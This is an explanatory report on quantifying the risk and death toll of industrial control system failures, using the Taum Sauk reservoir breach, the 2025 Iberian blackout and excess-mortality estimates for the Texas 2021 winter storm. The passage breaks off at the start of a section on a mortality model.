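# How Much Harm a Failing Control System Could Do, and What Near Misses Show About the Risk

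## What has to be estimated when a control system fails

A control system is the equipment and software that measure a physical process and send commands to keep it within limits. Control systems balance power grids, keep aircraft apart, release water from reservoirs and hold nuclear reactors at a steady output. Their failures range from a pump that runs too long to the flood of network signals that led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt flights nationwide in November 2026 (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

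To judge how dangerous a control system is, analysts must estimate how much harm a bad failure would do and how often to expect one. Nobody has seen the worst failure of most of these systems, so analysts must estimate its death toll with a model and its probability largely from lesser events, including failures that someone or something stopped in time. Many of the methods were developed in the nuclear industry from the 1970s on, but they can be explained with the example of a tank of liquid.

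### The control loop

A chemical works might use a pump to fill a tank while the plant draws liquid off at a varying rate. The operators want the level to stay at two meters. A gauge measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which is a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the two-meter target and computes a command that speeds up the pump motor if the level is low and slows it down if the level is high. The new pump speed changes the level, the gauge sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

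The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives general names for these parts. The gauge is a sensor, the two-meter target is a set point, and the pump motor is an actuator, as are valves and circuit breakers. The liquid in the tank is the controlled process. Together they form a control loop, and a large plant has many, some of which supply the set points for others. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators are also part of the system. They watch the process on screens and adjust the set points. NIST notes that in work as complex as air traffic control, operators have to make sure that each control action serves the larger purpose.

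Every part of the loop can fail. Suppose the gauge sticks at one and a half meters. The controller, working as designed, keeps the pump running until the tank overflows, while the operator's screen shows a plausible level the whole time. Even if the gauge reads correctly, a programming mistake or a motor switch welded shut could cause the same overflow. Each of these is an initiating failure, the first fault that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it.

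### Three questions about risk

Two American risk consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the analysis of risk to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that it would do, and the risk is the whole list:

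R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

One line for the tank might read "gauge sticks low, tank overflows, vapor reaches the houses next door," followed by a probability and a number of deaths. Another would cover a split pipe. Engineering students still learn this definition of risk as a triplet, and the *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opens with the same three questions.

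Without its probabilities, the list describes a hazard, which is a source of danger considered apart from its likelihood. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is far greater in a rowboat than on a liner. Safeguards reduce the risk and can in principle make it as small as anyone likes, but never zero.

Kaplan and Garrick accepted the objection that no list of scenarios is complete and that the one to worry about is the one nobody wrote down. They added a final line for "other" scenarios and estimated its probability from the evidence that none has happened yet, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives. The estimate is more reassuring the longer people have been watching. Thousands of plant-years without an unlisted scenario put a fairly low upper limit on the probability of one. For a new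 type of controller with two years of service, the limit is high enough that the unlisted scenarios could outweigh all the listed ones.

### The basic equation

For a single scenario, the three answers combine into one figure:

**expected deaths per year = rate of initiating failures × probability that every barrier fails × deaths if they do**

In symbols, E = λ × P × D. A barrier is any device, procedure or person that can stop an initiating failure from becoming an accident. The first two factors follow NRC practice, in which analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probability of the further failures needed for an accident, then add the results for all sequences that lead to the same outcome. The third factor is the expected number of deaths per accident.

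λ is a rate, the number of events per year, so unlike the probability P, it can exceed one. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms cross-references "probability" and "frequency" partly because people have confused them. D is the average toll over all the ways the accident could unfold. Using the worst case instead gives an upper limit, which may be useful but is no longer an expectation.

Now some invented numbers. The tank holds a toxic liquid, and its gauge sticks once every two years, so λ = 0.5. Two barriers stand in the way of an overflow. A separate high-level switch cuts power to the pump, and it fails one time in 100. An alarm also sounds, and an operator closes the inlet valve by hand, which goes wrong one time in 10. If the two barriers fail independently, P = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. An overflow kills 20 people on average. Then

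E = 0.5 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.01 deaths per year,

or one accident every 2,000 years, with 20 deaths when it comes.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the switch and the alarm fail independently. Suppose they share a power supply that is dead one time in 200 when the barriers are needed. P rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and expected deaths rise sixfold, to 0.06 per year. The power supply accounts for most of the risk even though it is more reliable than either barrier. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components or barriers at once.

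Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as probability times consequence because very different risks can then come out equal. An accident that kills 20 people once in 2,000 years and one that kills 2,000 people once in 200,000 years both average 0.01 deaths per year, but few people would regard them as the same risk, and they call for different preparations. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. Because the curve is itself uncertain, they used a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence. NRC also holds that the results of a risk assessment do not reduce to one number.

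The equation is still useful for keeping track of the estimates, provided the three factors are shown separately. They are rarely known equally well. For reactors, NRC considers the estimated frequency of core damage relatively firm, because engineers understand the protective systems well. The estimate of how much radioactive material would escape is less precise. The health effects and economic losses are the least certain, since they vary with conditions such as wind speed and direction. This ranking may not hold for other systems, because P may be as uncertain as D where nobody has studied the barriers closely.

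### Barriers, resets and residual risk

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes systems like the high-level switch in the example, which detect a dangerous condition and intervene to restore a safe state. These systems have their own sensors, controllers and actuators. Other barriers are passive, such as a dike around the tank or a wide gap between it and the houses. Others depend on people, such as alarm procedures, emergency plans and evacuation. A dike may keep the liquid from reaching anyone even though it does not prevent the overflow. A barrier that only partly succeeds lowers D instead of stopping the accident.

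All of these are normally added on top of the ordinary control loop and act when the loop has lost control of the process. Lundteigen points out that railway signaling and much machinery are exceptions, because their safety depends on the control functions working continuously. The loop is then itself a safety system, and a fault in it may have fewer barriers left to prevent harm than the same fault in a chemical plant.

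A reset is a barrier that puts a failing system into a known safe state. Restarting a computer, pressing an emergency stop and deliberately cutting off some electricity customers to save the rest of a grid are all resets. The tank's safe state is easy to identify because it only requires the pump to be off and the inlet valve closed. A safe state is harder to identify for other processes. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and cutting off electricity customers can put some of them in danger. A reset may therefore cause some harm while preventing greater harm.

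Residual risk is the risk that remains after every barrier, including resets, has been counted. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry *residual risk* (2013) distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added the remaining measures. A manufacturer's figure may therefore describe a different risk from the one that people nearby face. In the tank example, the original barriers cut expected deaths from 10 per year (0.5 × 20) to a residual risk of 0.01 per year. That estimate holds only as long as both barriers work as well as the analyst assumed.

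### Near misses and precursors

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. For example, the level gauge on a tank sticks during filling, and a high-level switch stops the pump with ten centimeters to spare. A precursor is a near miss or a hidden defect that completes part of a known path to an accident. A hidden defect may exist without causing any event, so if the high-level switch has seized, the tank may run normally for a year with one of its two barriers gone. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, call such a defect an accident pathogen and give the example of a nuclear plant whose emergency power has failed while the main supply still works.

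Usage varies, and Gnoni and Saleh concede that no definition is generally accepted. They describe an accident as a sequence of increasingly dangerous events. They call any sequence that stops before the accident a precursor, and one that stops close to it a near miss. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses a broader definition that includes all the "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents."

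NRC uses numerical thresholds instead. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) counts an initiating event as a precursor if the probability of core damage, given that the event has occurred, exceeds one in a million, or a higher threshold at some plants. For a defect without an initiating event, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted and apply the same threshold. If the probability or increase reaches one in 1,000, NRC calls the precursor "significant" and includes it in reports to Congress.

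A threshold of this kind requires a model good enough to calculate the probability. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that new or immature technologies may have no such model, and that too precise a definition can exclude events nobody anticipated. The word "known" in the definition of a precursor creates the same problem, because a near miss along a path that no analyst has identified does not count as a precursor until someone adds that path to the analysis.

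NRC's program excludes security-related reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme in which pilots and others describe incidents, also excludes sabotage and other criminal acts (Tamuz 2004, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*). Accidents and attacks are worth separating because past records help to predict how often gauges stick, but a λ or a P taken from accident records does little to predict the next attack. An attacker picks the moment, may disable the switch and the alarm together, and can change methods when the defenses improve. Much of the work on D applies to both, since the vapor is equally toxic however it got out. From here on, this report covers only accidental failure.

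### Too few accidents to count

The most direct way to measure a risk is to count accidents. This works well for common accidents, such as car crashes, but not for the tank. If one accident is expected every 2,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 20 years of operation is 99%. A tank ten times as dangerous would still have about a 90% chance of getting through those 20 years without an accident, so a clean record hardly helps to distinguish the two.

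Pooling helps where there are many similar installations. A thousand such tanks would have about ten accidents in 20 years, enough to estimate a rough rate. Kaplan and Garrick recommended a similar approach, in which analysts start from general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants, then revise the estimate with the plant's own history. But the United States has only one national air traffic system, and North America has only a handful of large interconnected grids. The biggest failures of the biggest systems provide few cases to pool, and waiting for more is not acceptable. Tamuz argues more generally that such accidents do too much harm for people to learn by trial and error.

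Analysts can break the accident into parts and collect evidence on each. In 20 years the single tank would have about ten stuck gauges, which is enough to estimate λ. If technicians test the high-level switch every month, they get 240 trials over the same period and can expect two or three failures. Analysts can use the two records together to help estimate the probability of an accident, even though neither record contains one. The National Academy of Engineering committee saw this abundance of data as one of the main attractions of precursors. It also thought precursors could help check the model. If two failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent, the model is wrong to assume independence, and analysts can discover this from the precursor records before an accident happens.

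Some of the probabilities will still rest on judgment. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this because they took probability to be a measure of how confident a person is entitled to be, given the evidence. When data are scarce, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." That is a fair reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. For a rare accident, an honest estimate will often be a range whose upper end is at least ten times its lower end.

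Near misses help us estimate λ and P, but they are much less useful for estimating D because the tank never overflowed. Even with records of ten thousand stuck gauges, we wouldn't know how many people the vapor would reach, how quickly they could get away, or how many would die. We have to estimate those numbers by tracing what would happen once the liquid left the tank.

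## How a control fault becomes physical harm

The tank in the example overflowed because a working controller received a false reading. A controller can also stop acting altogether. Even when its readings are true and all its parts work, it can do harm if an action that protects one machine damages the system around it.

When a controller stops, the outcome depends on what the process does without it. The tank may overflow if the pump motor holds its last speed, but not if the motor cuts out as soon as commands cease. Operators usually notice a dead controller quickly because its readings freeze or an alarm sounds, but a controller that acts only in emergencies can fail unnoticed, like the tank's seized high-level switch. On September 16, 2005, a programming mistake at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, cut the link between the high-water probes and the shutdown of one of the plant's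 two pumps. The pump ran normally all autumn, and investigators discovered the mistake only after the reservoir had burst. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, concluded that the mistake played no part in the accident. The other pump was the last one running, and its controller was working from false data.

### False data: the Taum Sauk reservoir

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water up a mountain. Two pumps lift the water about 250 meters from a lower reservoir to an upper one, usually at night. By day, the water runs back down through the same machines to generate electricity. A ring-shaped rock dike, topped by a concrete wall three meters high, enclosed the upper reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway to carry excess water safely away, so only the pump controls kept it from overflowing. Operators ran the pumps from a control center at another dam.

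In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, covered the inside of the reservoir with a watertight liner and installed new level sensors. These hung deep in the water inside plastic pipes and measured the pressure of the water above. To avoid drilling through the new liner, the installers fastened the pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. The current from the pumps pushed the pipes out of line, and the bending pipes pulled the sensors upward. A sensor that has risen one meter has one meter less water above it, so it reads one meter too low.

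One warning came on September 25, 2005, when waves driven by the remains of Hurricane Rita washed over the wall. Two days later, staff climbed onto their vehicle to look over the wall and found the water ten centimeters from the top, higher than the instruments showed. By early October they knew that the pipes had come loose. They had already added a small correction to the readings, and they now lowered the level at which the last pump would shut off by 60 centimeters, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls," according to an internal message. If the readings had been right, the pump would now have stopped 90 centimeters below the lowest point of the wall. But the pipes kept moving, and on the morning of December 13 the sensors read 1.3 meters lower than a separate pressure gauge in the power station, an error larger than the 90-centimeter margin.

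During the next filling, the reported level did not change for 12 minutes while the pumps added roughly 60 centimeters of water. Hendron and colleagues think the sensors were rising about as fast as the water. The first pump shut off automatically at 4:39 a.m. on December 14. At 5:15 an operator stopped the second pump by hand, following an instruction to stop it just before it would shut off automatically. The display showed the water a meter below the lowest point of the wall, but water had probably been pouring over that point for about eight minutes.

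Two backup probes near the top of the wall should have detected the high water and stopped the pumps. But the dike had settled unevenly since 1963, and the wall stood 30 centimeters higher where the probes hung than at its lowest point. Thirty-three of the wall's panels were lower than the upper probe, and water would have had to flow about 20 centimeters deep over the lowest panel to reach that probe. Originally, either probe could stop the pumps, but AmerenUE had changed the program so that both had to stay wet for a minute. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant, pointed out in its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) that this change removed a layer of redundancy. The water may have reached the lower probe, but it probably never reached the upper one.

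Water spilling over the wall eroded the rock at its foot until sections of the wall gave way. According to FERC, the breach grew to about 200 meters across, the outflow peaked within ten minutes at about 7,700 cubic meters per second, and the reservoir was empty in 25 minutes. The reservoir had held about 5.4 million cubic meters. The pump that overfilled it could deliver at most 85 cubic meters per second, so the peak flood was about 90 times the flow the controller had failed to stop.

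Whether the same fault causes a flood can depend on how the dam was built, so studying the pump controls alone is not enough to predict the harm. Pumps also overfilled Cabin Creek, a similar reservoir in Colorado, but its dam held. Hendron and colleagues attribute this largely to the dam's clean, compacted rock and gentler outer slope. Taum Sauk's builders simply dumped most of the rock in place, and some of it contained as much as 45% sand and finer material, which washes away easily.

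### Why nobody died at Taum Sauk

The flood stripped the mountainside to bedrock, swept vehicles off a highway and tore through a state park. It destroyed the park superintendent's house with his family of five inside and carried some of them as far as 400 meters. All five survived, but the three children needed hospital treatment. Rogers (2010) judged that the family would almost certainly have died if the house had stood 60 meters farther south.

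Water up to 12 meters deep covered the park's campground, which was empty before dawn in mid-December. In summer, the flood would probably have killed dozens of campers, according to the US Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO, 2015). Flood warnings didn't save anyone, because the National Weather Service, which issues them, heard about the breach about an hour after it happened, long after the reservoir had emptied.

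Luck mattered less farther down the valley. The pumps had just moved the lower reservoir's water up the mountain, so the lower reservoir was nearly empty and had room for most of the flood. The river in Lesterville, the nearest town, rose by about 60 centimeters and stayed within its banks. An analyst can count on some of this protection, though not on a flood coming in December, because filling the upper reservoir normally draws down the lower one.

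A death toll of zero is therefore a poor estimate of D, the expected number of deaths per accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that campers occupy the park on a quarter of all nights, and that a breach kills 40 people on those nights and nobody at any other time. D would then be 10, even though three out of four breaches would kill nobody.

### Locally correct action: the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), the association of Europe's grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. According to their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026), the blackout was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

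The main lines of the Spanish grid run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Operators hold the voltage near its target by balancing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without delivering energy to customers. A surplus raises the voltage. Long lines that carry little current produce reactive power, large coils called shunt reactors absorb it, and generators can produce or absorb it.

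The trouble began about half an hour earlier, when power and voltage in the grid started to swing. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes a first oscillation at 0.63 cycles per second and a second, from 12:19 to 12:22, at 0.21. Under a protocol that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed on, operators cut exports to France, connected more lines within Spain and changed how the direct-current link to France operated. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose because the lines now carried less current. It stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

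Little remained to hold the voltage down. Most large renewable plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power followed their output and did not respond to the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that these plants could have helped to control the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on these lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage at which plants disconnect.

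Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, worked out what this did to the reactive balance. At a typical power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.203 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so

500 × 0.203 ≈ 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr)

of absorption disappeared in 48 seconds, while the voltage was already rising. Then the disconnections began.

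| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Blackout |

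The plants disconnected because each had a relay, an automatic switch that protects the plant's equipment from excessive voltage. But the Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so the voltage rose on the rest of the grid when they disconnected. That pushed other plants over their voltage limits, and their disconnection raised the voltage further. The main line at Granada was at only 417.9 kV when the plants there disconnected. Relays often measure the voltage inside the plant, where it can be higher than on the grid, so operators watching the main lines may not see how close a plant is to disconnecting.

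The last automatic defense was load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. It is meant for a grid with too little generation, and the Iberian grid had too little by then. But disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, because they no longer absorb reactive power and the grid is more lightly loaded. ENTSO-E concluded that load shedding could not stop a collapse of this kind. Albustami and Taha, drawing on the panel's findings, write that load shedding worked correctly on the main grid while the excessive voltage persisted.

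The cascade also included plain faults. Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable requirements, some by relays that acted instantly when they should have waited. Better settings would have slowed the cascade and might have stopped it. But in much of the sequence, people and machines did what their rules prescribed, as the operators did when they damped the oscillations, so checking each device for defects would have found only part of the danger.

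The whole peninsula lost power within about 90 seconds of the drop in renewable output. Large power stations usually need electricity from the grid to start, so recovery began with a black start. Operators used the few stations that can start on their own to power small sections of the grid, then joined those sections together. Some first attempts failed. By 3:30 p.m. Spain had eight powered sections, according to Power Peak Digest. The Portuguese grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and the Spanish grid at 4:00 a.m., roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

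### Common causes and identical equipment

Taum Sauk's controller averaged the readings from three level sensors. Averaging reduces independent errors, because a reading that is too high tends to cancel one that is too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the sensors share. When the pipes bent, the sensors moved up together, so the average was as wrong as any single reading. This is a common-cause failure, like the dead power supply in the tank example.

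Engineers often estimate the effect with a single fraction, β, the share of a component's failures that disable its twin as well. If each of two identical barriers fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two barriers each fail one time in 100 (p = 0.01) and share no causes of failure, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each barrier's failures (β = 0.1), they fail together about 11 times as often, or once in about 930. If that shared cause also disables a third identical barrier, all three still fail together about one time in 1,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. Once two barriers are in place, reducing β therefore helps far more than adding another identical one.

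Identical equipment raises β because the copies share a design, a program, a supplier, operating limits and usually a maintenance crew. If a thousand solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, disconnect at slightly different voltages, a slow rise in voltage removes them a few at a time, which gives other controls some time to respond. If they all have the same setting, the same rise removes them all at once. In Spain, many small rooftop systems added to the cascade, and grid operators could not monitor them in real time.

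A common cause differs from a cascade, in which each failure brings on the next, but the Iberian blackout involved both. High voltage strained thousands of plants at the same time, and each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for those still running. A risk calculation needs to treat the two differently, since β describes components that fail together and doesn't measure how one failure changes the load on the rest.

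The usual remedy for common causes is diversity, which means measuring or protecting the same thing in different ways. At Taum Sauk, a pressure gauge in the power station also measured the reservoir's water level, and on December 13 it was close to the true level while the sensors in the reservoir were not. The plant did not use the gauge to control the pumps, partly because it was less precise and needed a correction whenever they were running. This was the wrong reason to ignore it as a backup, because a gauge that is off by 30 centimeters can still reveal a 130-centimeter error in the other sensors if its own error has a different cause.

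Diverse equipment is harder to maintain, and staff know each type less well. It also lacks the pooled records that make λ easy to estimate for identical units, although many identical units are more likely to fail together.

### Why a list of single faults is not enough

Grid operators plan for the grid to keep running after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator, and call a grid that can do this N−1 secure. Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the Iberian grid was N−1 secure all that morning. The first 355 MW to disconnect was 1.4% of Spanish demand.

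ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to several factors acting together, including the oscillations, the weak voltage control, the fast changes in output and the relay settings. The panel found no single root cause. The association's president, Damian Cortinas, called the blackout a "perfect storm of multiple factors," according to Euronews (2026).

There is good reason to doubt that the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a freak coincidence. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout*, the panel considered April 28 a typical spring day, with solar output much like that of the days before. Enlit reports that generators had also failed to provide the expected reactive power on earlier occasions. UKERC described the conditions as challenging but not unforeseeable. Excessive voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according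 to an ENTSO-E report that Balkan Green Energy News covered in April 2026.

Several of the factors also tend to occur together. On a sunny spring day, rooftop panels supply many homes directly, so the main lines carry less current and the voltage rises. Large solar plants that do not control voltage also provide much of the power that day. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance of them occurring together.

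Checking every combination of faults is no way out. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to check, but about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. What analysts can do is let P depend on the condition the system is in:

P = Σ P(condition) × P(accident | fault, condition)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid is fragile 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Losing a medium-sized plant causes a blackout half the time when the grid is fragile, and once in a million times when it isn't. If plant losses are equally likely at any time, the probability that one causes a blackout is P = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0005, and nearly all of that risk comes from the nine fragile hours. The probability is higher if the fragile condition also makes plants more likely to disconnect, as high voltage does.

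Watching for the fragile condition may therefore be more useful than lengthening the list of faults. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that calculates from the grid's present state whether each possible next event would push the voltage at any relay past its limit before the controls respond. In their simulations, including a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that set off further disconnections within the time it takes a relay to act. A real grid would be a harder test, since operators often do not know how owners have set their relays.

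Reporting thresholds, like lists of single faults, can hide a fragile condition. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but ENTSO-E's incident scale counts this as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the chapter reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The earlier oscillations did not count as violations either. If the cascade had stopped short of a blackout, the scale would have recorded the lost generation in Spain but not the excessive voltage behind it.

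### Four quantities that set the severity

One of these failures flooded a nearly empty valley, and the other cut off close to 60 million people but did little physical damage. Four quantities account for most of the difference, and an analyst can estimate them for a system that has never failed.

Reach is how much one controller affects, directly or through the things connected to it. The Taum Sauk controller controlled one reservoir, and the flood damaged about 130 hectares between the upper and lower reservoirs. In Spain, each relay controlled only a small part of the supply, but each disconnection affected the rest of the supply through the shared grid. Counting only what each relay controlled would have badly underestimated its reach, so the extent of the damage is a better guide. The blackout stopped near the French border, where the connecting lines disconnected, and the rest of Europe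 was almost unaffected.

The speed of a failure matters only relative to how fast people can respond. The useful measure is the time between the first visible sign and unavoidable harm, divided by the time people need to notice, decide and act. When this ratio falls below one, only automatic barriers can prevent the harm. The panel found that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds in Spain. A slow failure gives people time only if they can see it happening. At Taum Sauk, a single pump took 15 minutes to raise the water by 30 centimeters, which left ample time to stop it, but almost nobody ever went to look at the water.

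The third quantity is stored energy or, for a service, dependence. The water in the upper reservoir held mass × gravity × height, or

5.4 × 10⁹ kg × 9.8 m/s² × 250 m ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ joules,

about as much as 3,000 tons of TNT. Both pumps running at full flow would need almost nine hours to fill the reservoir, and it emptied in 25 minutes. This is how a small error in a pump command became a large flood. A power grid stores little energy that could hurt anyone directly. The danger lies in what people use the electricity for, such as breathing machines, water pumps, traffic signals and heating, and in how long each of these can do without it.

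Reversibility is how far, and how soon, the damage can be undone. In the Iberian blackout, relays spread the outage by disconnecting equipment, but they disconnected most of it before it could be damaged, so the grid was running again within 16 hours. A grid whose plants stayed connected until they burned out could take far longer to restore. St. Louis Public Radio (2010) reported that the Taum Sauk plant and the park had reopened only that spring, about four and a half years after the flood. AmerenUE agreed to pay Missouri $177 million, and ASDSO describes some of the environmental damage to the park as permanent.

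In the equation E = λ × P × D, reach and stored energy or dependence mainly affect D, because they determine how many people are in danger and how badly they could be hurt. Speed affects both P and D, because it determines whether an operator can act as a barrier and who can get away. Reversibility affects D through how long the harm continues. Most of the harm from a flood comes in the first minutes, so rebuilding the dam quickly saves hardly anyone. Harm from a blackout builds up hour by hour as batteries run down and water tanks empty, so each hour cut from the restoration can save lives.

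## Estimating deaths from the loss of a service

Deaths from a blackout are harder to identify than deaths from a flood, which happen at a place and time that investigators can establish. Most people who die because of a blackout die of heart disease or some other illness they already had, and the death certificate may not mention the power outage. Investigators can estimate the toll by adding up the deaths that doctors and coroners attribute to the blackout, or by taking deaths from all causes and subtracting the number expected without it. The second figure, called excess mortality, was roughly 3 to 24 times the attributed count for three large blackouts since 2003.

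### Attributed deaths

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power stations and gas supplies in Texas, and the grid operator disconnected millions of customers, many of them for days. The state's health department, Texas DSHS (2021), attributed a death to the storm only if a medical certifier had verified the connection. It learned of these deaths from certifiers' forms, death certificates and informal reports that it then checked. The total rose from 151 in May to 210 in July and 246 in the final report at the end of the year. Svitek reported in the Texas Tribune that the department classed 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible.

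Cold killed 161 of the 246 people (Insurance Journal, *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246*, 2022). Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Dangerous roads killed 22, carbon monoxide 19 and fires 10. A planner deciding whether to open heated shelters or hand out carbon monoxide alarms needs this breakdown, which a statistical total doesn't provide.

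The method's weakness is that certifiers often don't know the power was out. Reporters at BuzzFeed News found that only about a dozen of Texas's 254 counties have a medical examiner's office. In the others, elected officials who need no medical training confirm the cause of death, and the county has to pay for every examination it requests. People who die with a known illness are rarely autopsied, and hypothermia is hard to confirm unless someone took the person's temperature before they died.

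An 80-year-old man drove to his dialysis appointment, found the clinic closed because it had no power, and died the next morning in his freezing home. His death certificate gives cardiovascular disease as the cause. The county's chief medical examiner told reporters that the office would have counted such deaths if families had described the circumstances. In another county, the medical examiner changed an 89-year-old woman's cause of death from heart failure to exposure after a journalist asked about the case. She had needed supplemental oxygen, and her supply had been off for about 18 hours.

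### Excess mortality

Excess mortality avoids the question of what caused each death:

**excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths**

The observed number of deaths is a count, which may rise for months as late records arrive, while the expected number must be estimated with a model. For Texas, BuzzFeed News (2021) fitted a model to weekly deaths from 2015 through 2019, using a straight line for slow changes in the population and a smooth curve for the seasons. It extended the model to February 2021 to estimate the expected deaths for each week. It then subtracted deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying cause, because the pandemic was killing many Texans at the time. For the week ending February 20, it estimated 702 excess deaths, with a 95% interval from 426 to 978.

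The interval is wide because deaths vary from week to week for reasons no model captures. It extends 276 deaths either side of the estimate, so a smaller excess would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad week. If the storm had killed only the 246 people in the official toll, the statewide figures might not have shown it clearly. The same method found no clear excess for Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017.

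Some of this uncertainty comes from chance and cannot be removed. In Spain, about 1,160 people die on an ordinary spring day. If deaths are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the daily number is about its square root, or 34. Over three days, with 3,483 expected deaths, the standard deviation is 59. The total would fall within about 116 of the average 95% of the time, so even a perfect model could not detect a blackout that killed ten people.

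The two methods also differ in what they cover. The excess includes deaths that nobody connected with the event. It is also a net figure, so it goes down if fewer people die in crashes because fewer drive during a storm. The total also depends on the period covered. The official Texas count runs from February 11 to June 4, while the estimate of 702 covers a single week. For Hurricane Maria, which left much of Puerto Rico without power for months in 2017, the BuzzFeed analysts estimated 961 excess deaths in the first six weeks. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 over about five months, and the Puerto Rican authorities replaced their original count of 64 with that figure.

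Counting deaths over a longer period can also give a smaller total, because some of the people who die in a blackout would have died within days or weeks anyway. Deaths then fall below the expected number for a while. Epidemiologists call this mortality displacement. In a three-day total, a death brought forward by a week counts the same as one brought forward by 20 years.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

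News reports linked eight to ten deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, in which excessive voltage shut down the grids of Spain and Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, count seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, and attribute four of them to fires or to fumes from improvised sources of heat and power. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, cite press reports of ten deaths.

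García-García and colleagues work with MoMo, Spain's daily mortality monitoring system, which collects records from 4,128 civil registries covering 94% of the population. The blackout interrupted these records for a few days, and the registries sent them later. MoMo counted 3,630 deaths from April 28 to 30, which was 147 more than the 3,483 expected (95% interval −35 to 330). Deaths were 20 below the expected number on the day of the blackout, 84 above it the next day, and 83 above it the day after.

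The interval includes zero, so the excess could be chance. García-García and colleagues also calculated the same three-day figure for 162 spring days in six years, leaving out the years when COVID-19 distorted mortality most. April 28, 2025, had the twelfth-highest figure, so an excess at least that large occurs on about one spring day in 14, usually without a blackout.

The interval may be too wide, however. It is about three times as wide as the interval for a single day, which would be right if the model's errors on all three days went in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would run from roughly 40 to 250, excluding zero. The right width is probably somewhere in between, because only some causes of error last for days.

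Konstantinoudis and Riou built a more detailed model, with separate estimates for each country, sex and age group:

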